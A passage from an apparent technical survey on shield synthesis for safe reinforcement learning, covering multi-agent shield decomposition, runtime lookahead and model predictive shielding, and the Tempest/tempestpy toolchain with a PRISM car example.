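Splitting can save time even when it increases the total number of states. In the largest Obstacle maze, the four overlapping parts have about 580 states in total, compared with 401 in the undivided model. The split method finished in 27 minutes, while the undivided one ran out of time.

Carr and colleagues write that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but the increase in state counts is smaller. The largest model solved without splitting has 10,368 states. Among the models solved with splitting whose size they give, the largest has 49,235, less than five times as many. They give no state count for the widest Evade grid. If the number of states grows with the fourth power of the width, because the model tracks two positions, this grid has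 about 166,000 states, 16 times the earlier maximum.

In the learning experiments, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during training, while agents with either kind of shield committed none. Agents with the split shield succeeded in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for the undivided shield, but both reached 95% after training. The researchers chose the regions by hand. They suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them, which would leave fewer borders where the shields can disagree.

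## Computing shields for many agents

In the grid examples so far, one learning agent had a shield and the other agents were part of the environment. In a fleet of warehouse robots, every agent may be learning, and a shield can restrict them all. Some losing positions then become winning. For example, two pursuers that trap an agent in a corner are harmless if the shield can make them stay where they are.

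However, the number of joint actions now grows exponentially with the number of agents, as does the number of joint states. If each of n agents has m states and k actions, there are m^n joint states and k^n joint actions, so a complete shield covers up to (mk)^n state-action pairs. Ten agents on the 10 × 10 grid, with five moves each, have 10^20 joint states and about 9.8 million joint actions.

### One shield for all agents

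*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) starts with a centralised post-shield for the joint action. When the shield corrects a joint action, it changes as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action is changed receives a penalty, so that the agent learns to avoid such actions.

Their example has a blue and an orange robot in a corridor of six cells. The environment abstraction records only the difference d between the robots' positions, which has 11 possible values, compared with 36 joint positions. The safety rule forbids d = 0. It must also forbid neighbouring robots from swapping cells, because d never becomes 0 when they pass through each other. If blue is directly left of orange and stays there while orange tries to move left, the shield makes orange stay too.

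ElSayed-Aly and colleagues solved the games with the synthesis tool Slugs on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Each shield they tested took less than two minutes to compute. But on their four grid maps, they could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents.

### Shields for parts of the map

The same paper introduces the factored shield, a set of smaller shields that each cover one part of the map. To cross a border between parts, an agent must leave one shield and join another, and both must allow the move. Otherwise the agent takes a default action, such as staying put.

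Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the corridor and another covers cells 4 to 6. Blue stays in cell 3 while orange tries to move there from cell 4. The left shield rejects the move, so orange stays in cell 4 even though the right shield would have let it leave. The right shield must therefore keep any third robot out of cell 4 until orange has gone. Each shield's game includes this worst case, so a rejected agent can always take the default action. This approach works for robots that can stop within one step, but not for fast-moving cars.

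ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained two agents on the four maps, with one shield for each 3 × 3 block. The table shows the average number of steps the trained agents needed to reach their targets.

| Map | Shortest route | No shield | Centralised shield | Factored shield | Collisions without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
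| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. The agents took between 4% and 17% more steps with the factored shield than with the centralised one, partly because they had to wait at borders. These figures measure interference only indirectly, since the researchers did not count how often the shields changed an action.

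Factored shields were also tested on two navigation tasks with four agents, too many for a centralised shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward.

The size of each factored shield depends on how many agents it can handle at once, not on how many there are in total. In a 3 × 3 block, each agent is in one of nine cells or outside, so a shield for two agents has about 100 joint positions, while a shield for nine would have a billion. The method therefore works well only if few agents meet at once, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*.

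Dynamic shields remove the fixed borders. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a method in which each agent starts with its own shield, covering the states it can reach in the next k steps. A program groups agents that are close together, merges their shields and splits them again when the agents move apart.

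With k = 2, an agent on an open grid can reach 13 cells. If ten agents travel in five separate pairs, each merged shield covers 13^2 = 169 joint positions. If all ten gather, they need a single shield covering up to 13^10 joint positions, about 1.4 × 10^11. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes centralised shielding in that case.

Their guarantee is also weaker, since the agents learn the model of the environment from experience and safety therefore holds only with high probability. Brorholt and colleagues add that looking k steps ahead cannot guarantee safety forever.

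### Local shields that need no communication

Centralised, factored and dynamic shields combine information about several agents at runtime. If the agents cannot communicate, each needs a local shield that uses only that agent's observations. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) compute such shields by splitting up a finished centralised shield.

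For each state of the shield and each observation, the algorithm described in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions to the agents' individual lists as long as every combination of listed actions remains safe. Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

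Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a bridge that can carry only one. A centralised shield allows three joint actions: both wait, only robot 1 enters, or only robot 2 enters. If the algorithm starts with both waiting, it can add "enter" to robot 1's list, but it can't then add "enter" to robot 2's list because both might enter at once. Robot 2 then has to wait even when robot 1 waits. With n robots around the bridge, a centralised shield allows n + 1 joint actions, but independent lists allow at most two.

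The local shields of Melcer and colleagues performed about as well as centralised ones in several tasks. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid experiments, including one in which the agents have momentum, whereas training without a shield led to thousands. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the approach to agents that observe different things.

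Splitting the shield removes the need for communication, but the algorithm takes a centralised shield as its input, so an engineer must first solve a joint game with up to m^n states. If that game cannot be solved for three agents, the algorithm cannot be used for them.

Hidden information makes the computation harder still. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) also builds a global shield first. Each state of the global shield includes a set of joint positions the agents might be in, and each state of a local shield is a set of these global states. Both constructions can grow exponentially.

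One of their examples has two agents that see nothing. The user writes a schedule of safe joint positions that leads both agents to their targets, and each local shield only has to track the current step. PRISM confirmed that the agents cannot collide and that the shields always allow at least one action.

The other experiments used random moves on small grids. A 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles has seven free cells, so two agents have 42 joint positions without a collision and three agents have 210. The less restrictive of two shields prevented every collision. Two agents that could see two cells in each direction reached their targets in 93% of runs. When they could see nothing, they reached their targets in 30% of runs, and in 33% the local shields had no action that was guaranteed to be safe. With three agents that could see one cell in each direction, the local shields had no such action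 in 41% of runs.

### Local rules in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid solving the joint game by using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield relies on rules that other agents' shields enforce. Their main example is a platoon of cars in one lane, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car. Once per second, each of the other cars changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse.

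The global rule requires every distance to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. The engineer first splits it into local rules φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which must together imply the global rule. Here, φ_i requires car i to keep a safe distance from the car in front.

The solver then reduces the model to the variables that agent i can observe and treats everything else as the environment's choice. It counts an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. The resulting game has a shield for car 1, at the back of the platoon, but not for car 2, because car 1 might hit it. A collision in the model stops both cars, so car 2 could not then get out of the way if car 3 reversed.

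To solve this, the method handles the agents in order and lets agent i rely only on the rules of agents 1 to i − 1. Let T be the joint model, and let T_(<i) be the same model without the joint actions that the least restrictive shield for φ₁, …, φ_(i−1) would block. For agent 1, nothing is removed. The condition for each agent is:

T_(<i), reduced to what agent i observes, has a shield for φ_i.

In the platoon, nobody has to compute the joint shield in this definition. The assumption simply rules out collisions caused by the car behind.

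Brorholt and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for every agent, the local shields together enforce the global rule, provided there is always a joint action that all of them allow. Each shield restricts only its own agent's actions, so the deadlock between intersected shields described in the previous section cannot occur as long as the agents can combine their actions freely.

The fixed order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose both robots at the bridge have the local rule that they must never be on it together. If each shield assumed that the other robot would keep this rule, the solver would remove the joint action "both enter" from both models. Entering would then seem safe for each robot, and both could enter at once. With a fixed order, robot 1 can assume nothing about robot 2 and has to wait. Robot 2 can rely on robot 1 waiting, so it may enter or wait.

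### Synthesis times and the order of learning

Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, two of which were learning agents. They stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. At that pace, the computation would have taken more than 16 days.

Reducing the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres allowed a comparison. At 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds. The cars all have the same kind of observations and rules, so nine learning agents in a platoon of ten cars could use copies of this shield.

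The difference is so large because the joint game has far more states. By a rough count, if speeds are even numbers and distances are whole metres, the local game has about 51,000 states, while the joint game has about 160 million for three cars and more than 10^32 for ten.

The second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units, each controlled by an agent. An agent observes a clock and the level of its own tank, and can open or close three inflows. It cannot stop other units from drawing on its tank. The plant needs only two different local shields, one for units with one outflow and one for units with two. Computing both took less than a second. Brorholt and colleagues consider a joint shield for the plant infeasible and did not compute one.

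The local shields can also make learning easier. One agent depends on another if the second agent's actions affect what the first observes. If these dependencies contain no cycle, the agents can learn one at a time, each after the agents it depends on. Each finished policy then becomes part of the environment for the remaining agents. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning.

In the platoon, a car's observations depend on the cars ahead, so learning can proceed from front to back. The shields rule out collisions from behind, and their assumptions run in the opposite direction. The two orders are also opposite in the plant, where learning begins with unit 10 but the shields rely on units with lower numbers.

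Each agent encounters the same distribution of observations during training as it does once all agents are trained. Each agent minimizes only its own cost, so the overall result may not be the best possible. But if every agent finds a unique optimum, no agent's policy can change without raising some agent's cost.

In the ten-car platoon, the cost is the sum of the distances between cars over 100 seconds, so lower values mean closer driving. Random shielded driving averaged 71,871, and cascading learning reached 26,435. A single shielded learner controlling all the cars did little better than random driving, even with more training. In the plant, cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner.

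### Contracts found by search

Brorholt and colleagues wrote the local rules by hand and describe finding suitable ones as "an art". Adalat and colleagues automate part of this work. Their method searches for a contract, which consists of one local obligation per agent, each written as a safety rule in temporal logic.

In one of their tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back. If the runner's shield can't rely on the other agents, the shield has to stop the runner from going through the doors. A contract can require each of the others to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, which allows the runner to go through.

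The program generates combinations of short obligations from a given vocabulary. For each combination, it checks whether the obligations together imply the global rule and whether the agents can meet all of them from the initial state onwards.

For the second check, the program forms the product of the joint model with one automaton for each obligation. It solves this game in the usual way, except that a state stays in the candidate set only if no obligation is broken and there are non-empty action lists R₁, …, R_n such that

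every joint action in R₁ × … × R_n leads only to states that are still in the set.

If the initial state remains at the end, the contract passes, and each agent's local shield allows the actions on its list. Agents may rely on one another's obligations circularly because the program checks the whole contract at once. To use the shields without communication, each agent must be able to determine its current list from its own observations.

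The check still requires the joint game, because the product contains every joint state of the model and adds the states of the automata. Requiring action lists limits which combinations the agents may choose from, but it doesn't reduce the number of winning states, because a single safe joint action already gives each agent a list of one action.

Several contracts usually pass. During learning, a selection algorithm tries them for blocks of episodes and favours those that have recently earned the most reward. At the bridge, it could learn which robot should give way. The algorithm changes contracts only between episodes, so the agents remain safe throughout.

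Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two or three learning agents each. The table shows how many contracts the program considered and how many passed. The last column shows whether ordinary local shields, which must be safe whatever the other agents do, existed for the same global rule.

| Task | Contracts considered | Contracts passed | Ordinary local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
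| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Routing on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Joint food collection | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 | No |
| Warehouse queue | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In the three tasks where ordinary local shields existed, contracts led to higher rewards, which approached those of a shielded learner that controlled all the agents centrally. The comparison covers 15 learning methods but omits the splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues and the ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues.

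The results provide little evidence about large systems. The platoon in these tests has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and distances up to 20, which gives about 10,000 combinations of whole-number values. Training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields, but the reported times exclude the search for contracts.

### What each method gives up

The methods differ in which game they solve, who divides it and how much coordination survives.

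| Method | Joint game over all agents | Who divides the problem | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised shield | Required | Nobody | Any safe joint action |
| Factored shield | Avoided if few agents meet | Engineer, by region | Within a region, with delays at borders |
| Dynamic shield | Avoided unless all agents gather | Program, by distance | Within each group |
| Melcer and colleagues | Required | Algorithm | Only what independent action lists allow |
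| Brorholt and colleagues | Avoided | Engineer, by rule and order | What the local rules provide for |
| Adalat and colleagues | Required | Search over a given vocabulary | What the selected contract provides for |

Local rules can be stricter than the global rule they replace. In the chemical plant, the global rule prohibits any of the ten tanks from overflowing, but it only prohibits tanks 9 and 10 from running empty. Unit 9 cannot meet its demand if the units that supply it run empty, so the local rules prohibit any tank from running empty. The stricter rules exclude some harmless behaviour but make the separate shields possible.

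The reward lost to such restrictions is hard to measure because no joint shield exists for comparison. In the platoon, the best unshielded policy had a cost of 16,854, well below the shielded cars' 26,435, but it achieved this by keeping the cars very close together, at the risk of a crash. In the plant, the shielded agents did better than the best unshielded policy, which had a cost of 291, despite the stricter rules.

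Contracts recover coordination that independent shields lose. They also reduce the manual work, but someone still has to define the vocabulary for expressing obligations. In the warehouse task, this vocabulary includes a statement that a robot does not block another in the queue. The search can only find obligations that the vocabulary can express.

For systems with a clear direction of flow, such as a platoon or a production line, the ordered method is the only one here that has produced shields for about ten agents with a permanent guarantee and no communication. It is harder to apply to robots that cross paths in all directions, because any fixed order makes some robots give way even when the others do not need to pass.

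## Computing the shield at runtime with limited lookahead

The methods so far compute the shield before the agent starts, and most of that work concerns situations the agent will never meet. In a game with 10^12 states, an agent that makes one decision per second visits at most 31.5 million states in a year, or 0.003% of the total. A runtime shield analyses only what could happen within the next few steps. It doesn't need the whole model or a large table, and it can handle a map that was unknown in advance. However, the analysis takes time at every decision, and the shield misses any danger beyond the last step it examines.

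Computing the shield at runtime saves the most work when a complete table would be very large. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose perception returns a set of possible states instead of a single one. A complete shield needs an entry for every such set, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception distinguishes. A runtime shield computes entries only for the sets that occur.

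### Using the time between decisions

Many agents don't have to decide at every step. A robot in a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until it reaches the next crossing. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) computes the shield for that crossing while the robot is still in the corridor.

Suppose the crossing is six steps away. The program builds a small MDP that starts in the current state. For the first six rounds only the other agents make choices, so they may be in various positions when the robot arrives. These possible situations are called first decision states. From there the model covers another h rounds, in which all agents may make choices. Each state also records how many rounds have passed, so the model contains no loops and its probabilities are easy to compute.

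For each corridor the robot could take next, Storm computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon. This probability is an average over the first decision states, weighted by their probabilities. If another robot is equally likely to turn left or right, and a corridor leads to a certain collision in one case and none in the other, the corridor's computed risk is 0.5, but the actual risk is 0 or 1 once the other robot has turned.

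The program can therefore update the shield after each such choice if there is time. It keeps the values already computed for the states of the small MDP and looks up the result for the new starting state. A corridor with risk 0 needs no update, because it is safe within the horizon whatever the others do. The shield then applies a relative or absolute threshold to these risks.

The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the robot may reach the crossing before the result is ready. It then has to wait, which only works if waiting is safe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method for tasks in which the average time between decisions exceeds the average analysis time. They also advise a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings. If every state requires a decision, the program has almost no time to compute and the small MDPs become too large.

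### Times and results in Snake

The test case was a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake collects apples of its own colour and must not run into the other snake or itself. The researchers report no state counts, but they give an upper bound that grows as

h · l^(n_a) · l^(n_e),

where l is the length of the snakes, and n_a and n_e are the numbers of decision states that the two snakes can reach within h steps. For l = 15, h = 15 and three decision states each, the expression comes to about 171 million. The actual models were probably much smaller, given how quickly Storm analysed them.

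Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 shield computations for each setting, with horizons from 10 to 29 steps. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below one second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. Near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon but hardly changed when the snakes had 15 segments instead of 10, although longer snakes greatly increase the number of configurations in the whole game.

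The researchers contrast these times with the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for their largest PAC-MAN maze. But that computation produced a table, so every later query needs only a lookup. A long training run with a runtime shield can require as many model-checking calls as building the table did, unless the program stores and reuses its results.

Agents that learn behind a shield come to depend on it, so the shield must also be computed after training. In one experiment, Könighofer and colleagues rewarded a snake for cutting off its opponent, a risky way to win. With some shields, the agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the trained agents won.

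| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, risk threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

The shield used a threshold of 0.01 in all these games, and no agent lost through a collision while it was active. When agents played without the shield, the one that had also trained without it did best, and penalties only partly closed the gap between it and the others.

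### Searching ahead in a simulator

A shield can also look ahead without a written model if it has a simulator. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) does this for Atari 2600 games by treating the game programs as black boxes and running them in an emulator. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, plus some registers and timers, but the memory alone allows 2^1024 combinations.

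They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and checked them using the life counter, the score or the colours of certain pixels. In Assault, for example, the player's gun must not overheat, and in Bowling, every throw must hit at least one pin. They first tested seven trained agents without a shield. All seven broke 24 of the rules, and only four rules held for every agent.

The shield, called a bounded-prescience shield, first simulates what the agent would do over the next H steps. If no violation occurs, the agent carries on. Otherwise the shield goes back and tries other actions until it finds a safe path of length H. Among the actions that start such a path, it picks the one the agent rates highest. If there is no safe path, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

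One safe path is enough because the games are deterministic once they have started. The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule that requires every continuation to be safe, but the formal definition requires only one. Some Atari test setups repeat the agent's actions at random. In those setups, the shield would have to account for every possible repetition, as in a game against an environment.

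With n actions per step and a lookahead of H steps, the search may have to try n^H paths. An Atari controller has 18 actions, so five steps give 18^5 = 1,889,568 paths and ten steps give about 3.6 × 10^12. The search usually ends much sooner because the first path it tries is often safe and it stores unsafe paths from one step to the next.

The researchers tested the shield with H = 5 on two agents, one trained with DQN and the other with IQN. With the shield, both obeyed all the "shallow" rules, whose violations an agent can still prevent within the last ten frames. The rule against overheating in Assault is shallow because the player only has to stop firing. But the DQN agent still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, and the IQN agent broke 21. In Bowling, the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, and looking ahead even 100 frames would involve about 3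 × 10^125 possible paths.

### What a finite horizon guarantees

A shield with lookahead k allows an action only if the agent can avoid a violation immediately and for k further steps, whatever the environment does. This is the same as requiring every successor to lie in the candidate set that remains after pass k of the backward computation. In the car game, the set stops shrinking after two passes, so k = 2 is enough for the exact shield.

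With k = 1, the shield wrongly allows the car to accelerate at (d=6, v=2), which can lead to (d=3, v=3). The shield checked only that the car could survive one more step from there, which it can by braking. But braking may lead to (d=1, v=2), where no action can rule out a crash. The shield detects this danger only when the car is already at (d=3, v=3), where it finds no action to allow.

The required depth is usually unknown in advance. Every pass that changes the candidate set removes at least one state, so the depth cannot exceed the number of safe states. In a large game, this bound is too high to be useful. Finding the exact depth generally requires running passes until the set stops changing, which means solving the game.

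We can sometimes calculate a sufficient lookahead depth k from the physics. If the car's top speed were 30 instead of 3, with gaps large enough to match, the last unavoidable crash would come on the 29th braking step, so k = 29 would suffice. But with two actions and two environment moves per step, an exhaustive search over 29 steps would face up to 4^29, or about 2.9 × 10^17, combinations. A maze with several pursuers has no such simple formula for the depth.

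Probabilistic shields can also let the total risk of a run exceed the threshold. Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep the total risk within a limit and become more permissive as the agent runs, by allowing specific actions after specific histories. These runtime extensions depend on each state's lowest achievable risk over an unlimited future, which a short lookahead cannot determine. A permissive shield can also require a very large set of histories.

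### Backup policies and safe end states

A short lookahead can guarantee permanent safety if the shield accepts only paths that end in a state already known to be safe forever. For a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, standing still may be such a state. With this rule, a shield whose lookahead is too short blocks harmless actions but never allows a dangerous one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses a backup policy to find these paths. The engineer supplies the policy and an invariant set, which is a set of states from which the policy keeps the robot safe forever. Before each action, the shield simulates the action and then the backup policy for up to N steps. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without a violation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for that step.

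The proof is by induction. The robot starts in the invariant set, so the backup policy can keep it safe. The shield allows a learned action only if the backup policy can still bring the robot to safety afterwards. If the shield rejects the action, the robot follows a backup path that an earlier check confirmed. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, although each check looks only N steps ahead.

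In the car game, the backup policy can be to brake, and the invariant set contains the states with speed 0 and a gap of at least 1. The shield simulates at most three braking steps after each action. It can assume e = 0 throughout, because a smaller gap is never an advantage. The states that pass the check are exactly the 24 winning states. At a top speed of 30, the shield would simulate one path of about 30 steps instead of searching 4^29 combinations.

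The time a check takes grows linearly with N. If a check takes too long, Bastani suggests treating it as failed and using the backup policy, so a missed deadline reduces performance but not safety. The Snake shield instead relies on the agent being able to wait.

The policy that brings the robot back to the invariant set can be a neural network with no proof of safety, because the shield simulates it each time. Only the invariant set needs a proof. For example, a pole balanced at rest on a cart would fall at the slightest disturbance, so Bastani adds a standard linear controller and computes a region in which the controller provably keeps the pole up.

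However, the backup policy limits what the shield permits. If a car could avoid an obstacle by steering but its backup policy only brakes, the shield forces it to slow down unnecessarily early. Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a backup policy imposes a specific action, while an ordinary shield lets the agent choose any safe action. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the resulting loss of performance by planning a way back to safety that also earns as much reward as possible.

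The original method assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random disturbances. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that this extension uses random samples to establish that recovery is likely, and that all these methods need a description of the safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data, and its guarantee also holds only with high probability. If the shield runs at every step, its checks take up most of the training time.

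Another way to protect the safety guarantee is to use lookahead only for performance. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a safety controller computed beforehand determines which actions are safe, and the agent looks N steps ahead to choose the most rewarding of these. A short horizon can therefore reduce the reward without making the agent unsafe.

### Exploring forward without a horizon

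On-the-fly game solving also explores forward from the current or initial state, but it doesn't stop at a fixed depth. *On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Dense-Time Systems* (Tripakis and Altisen, 1999) presents an early version that returns a controller as soon as it finds one, without generating the whole state space. This approach saves less work for a complete pre-shield, which must classify every action as safe or unsafe, than for a single controller, which needs only one safe action in each state it can reach.

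*Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David et al., 2005) combines forward exploration with backward updates. Its basic algorithm solves games in which a player tries to reach a goal. The algorithm keeps a list of transitions to examine and marks each visited state as "won" or "not yet won". For each state, it also records which transitions depend on whether that state is won. When it finds that a state is won, the algorithm puts these transitions back on the list, so that the result propagates backwards through the explored part of the game. Each transition enters the list at most twice, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

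To solve a safety game, the algorithm swaps the players and checks whether the environment can force a violation. It can stop as soon as it finds that the environment wins from the initial state. To conclude that the agent can stay safe, the basic algorithm must first empty its list of work left to process. By then, every remaining path has led back to states it has already examined, so the agent can stay safe forever. A search limited to H steps stops with some paths unfinished and treats them as safe.

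The paper's main contribution is a version for timed games, which have real-valued clocks. The algorithm handles ranges of clock values at once. Cassez and colleagues tested it on a production cell, where a two-armed robot moves metal plates between a conveyor belt and a press. On a computer with 3 GB of memory, the basic version failed at five plates. The version that worked best on large problems also spreads known losses backwards, so it can sometimes stop early when the controller cannot win. It handled seven plates in 124 seconds and 319 MB when the controller could win, and in 4,075 seconds and 2,090 MB when it could not.

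These games were about reaching a goal. If the players are swapped to give a safety game, proving that the agent can stay safe corresponds to the slower case. Forward exploration may therefore save a shield designer less time than the faster results suggest. The method later became part of the tool UPPAAL.

### Adapting a shield when the rules change

A robot in unknown terrain discovers obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes the safety rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does part of the shield computation in advance and the rest at runtime. The engineer first lists all the basic rules that might apply, such as "stay out of cell 17". The rule at any moment combines some of these. Because r basic rules have 2^r combinations, too many to prepare individually, the program computes only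 one shield for each basic rule in advance.

At runtime, the program selects the shields for the obstacles currently in view and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. Because the shields were computed separately, this can leave some states with no allowed action. The program removes these states and any actions that might lead to them, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the same as solving the game for the combined rule from scratch, but the program starts with far fewer actions to examine.

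In the experiments, a simulated vehicle senses a square area two units wide. A grid divides the vehicle's position and direction into cells, and every position cell is a potential obstacle. The coarsest grid has 20 × 20 = 400 position cells, so preparing for every combination of obstacles would require 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, shields. The table shows the preparation times on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

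| Cell width (position) | Cell width (direction, radians) | Building the model | Computing the basic shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

In 70 random navigation tasks for each grid, adapting the shield took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. This was almost always faster than computing a shield from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. But the vehicle model has a control step of 0.1 seconds, so a one-second update spans ten steps. A real vehicle would need faster updates, longer steps or a safe way to wait.

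The shield must also ensure that a safe action will be available at the next step, when new obstacles may have come into view. Corsi and colleagues surround the visible area with an imaginary fence and treat everything outside it as unsafe. The vehicle may then move only if it can remain safe within the visible area, much as a backup policy would require.

Corsi and colleagues argue that switching from one shield to the next is safe because some of the ground behind the fence turns out to be free. Their argument does not cover ground that drops out of view behind the vehicle and becomes part of the new fence, so a safe manoeuvre must not depend on that ground. They report no collisions, but the vehicle sometimes got stuck. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still, and they leave moving ones for future work.

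## Tools for finite and probabilistic models: Storm, Tempest and PRISM-games

Storm computed the risks used in both the PAC-MAN and Snake shields. Tempest, which is built on Storm, produces shields directly. Pranger and Könighofer write that Tempest is, to the best of their knowledge, the only available tool for shield synthesis in probabilistic environments. In June 2026 they presented tempestpy, a Python library that connects Tempest to standard reinforcement learning software.

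Tempest can still synthesize shields only for small state spaces, mainly because it relies on explicit-state models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic synthesis.

### From a model file to a running shield

The work begins with a model in the PRISM language, which describes a system through variables with finite ranges and commands that change them. This is the car game, with a probability of 0.1 for e = 0:

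```
mdp
formula slow = max(v-1, 0);
formula fast = min(v+1, 3);

module car
  d : [0..7] init 7;
  v : [0..3] init 0;
  [brake] d>0 -> 0.1 : (v'=slow) & (d'=max(d-slow, 0))
               + 0.9 : (v'=slow) & (d'=min(max(d-slow+1, 0), 7));
  [accelerate] d>0 -> 0.1 : (v'=fast) & (d'=max(d-fast, 0))
                    + 0.9 : (v'=fast) & (d'=min(max(d-fast+1, 0), 7));
  [brake] d=0 -> true;
endmodule

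label "crash" = (d=0);
```

Each command gives an action's name, the condition under which the action is available, and its possible results with their probabilities. The last command keeps a crashed car where it is.

The user then passes the model, the safety property and a threshold to tempestpy:

```
factory = ShieldFactory(model="car.prism",
                        property='Pmin=? [ F<=15 "crash" ]')
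shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05))
```

The property stands for the lowest achievable probability of a crash within 15 steps. If the model contains opponents, the property also lists the players the shield controls, and the tool assumes that all others act as harmfully as possible.

Tempest computes these probabilities by value iteration. It gives crash states the value 1 and all other states the value 0, then repeatedly applies

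p_k(s) = min_a Σ P(s, a)(s') · p_(k−1)(s'),

which makes p_k(s) the lowest achievable probability of a crash within k steps. In the car game, only four states besides the crashes ever get a value above 0:

| Pass | d=3, v=3 | d=2, v=3 | d=1, v=2 | d=1, v=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1 |

The risk formula then gives the risk of each action. Accelerating at speed 2 has a risk of 0.001 with a gap of 6, 0.028 with a gap of 5 and 0.271 with a gap of 4. A threshold of 0.05 therefore allows it with a gap of 6 or 5, and a threshold of 0.01 allows it only with a gap of 6. The factory stores the risks, so the user can try another threshold without running the model checker again.

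From the initial state in this file, the car can reach only 27 of the 32 states. It never gets to speed 3 with a gap of 6, for example, because accelerating to that speed closes the gap too much. If the real car might start there, the modeller has to add that state as an initial state.

At runtime, the user's translation function turns each observation into values for d and v. If one unit of distance is 5 metres, a measured gap of 23.7 metres should become d = 4, because rounding up would make the car appear safer than it is. But careful rounding alone does not make the grid a correct model of continuous motion.

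The last step is to wrap the learning environment. The library's wrappers use the interface of Gymnasium, a widely used Python library for reinforcement learning environments. The pre-shield wrapper gives the learning algorithm a true or false value for each action, showing whether it is allowed, so the algorithm must be able to restrict its choices to the allowed actions. The post-shield wrapper works with any algorithm, but the agent may be misled during learning when the shield replaces its actions. The user chooses the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

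### Experiments in MiniGridSafe

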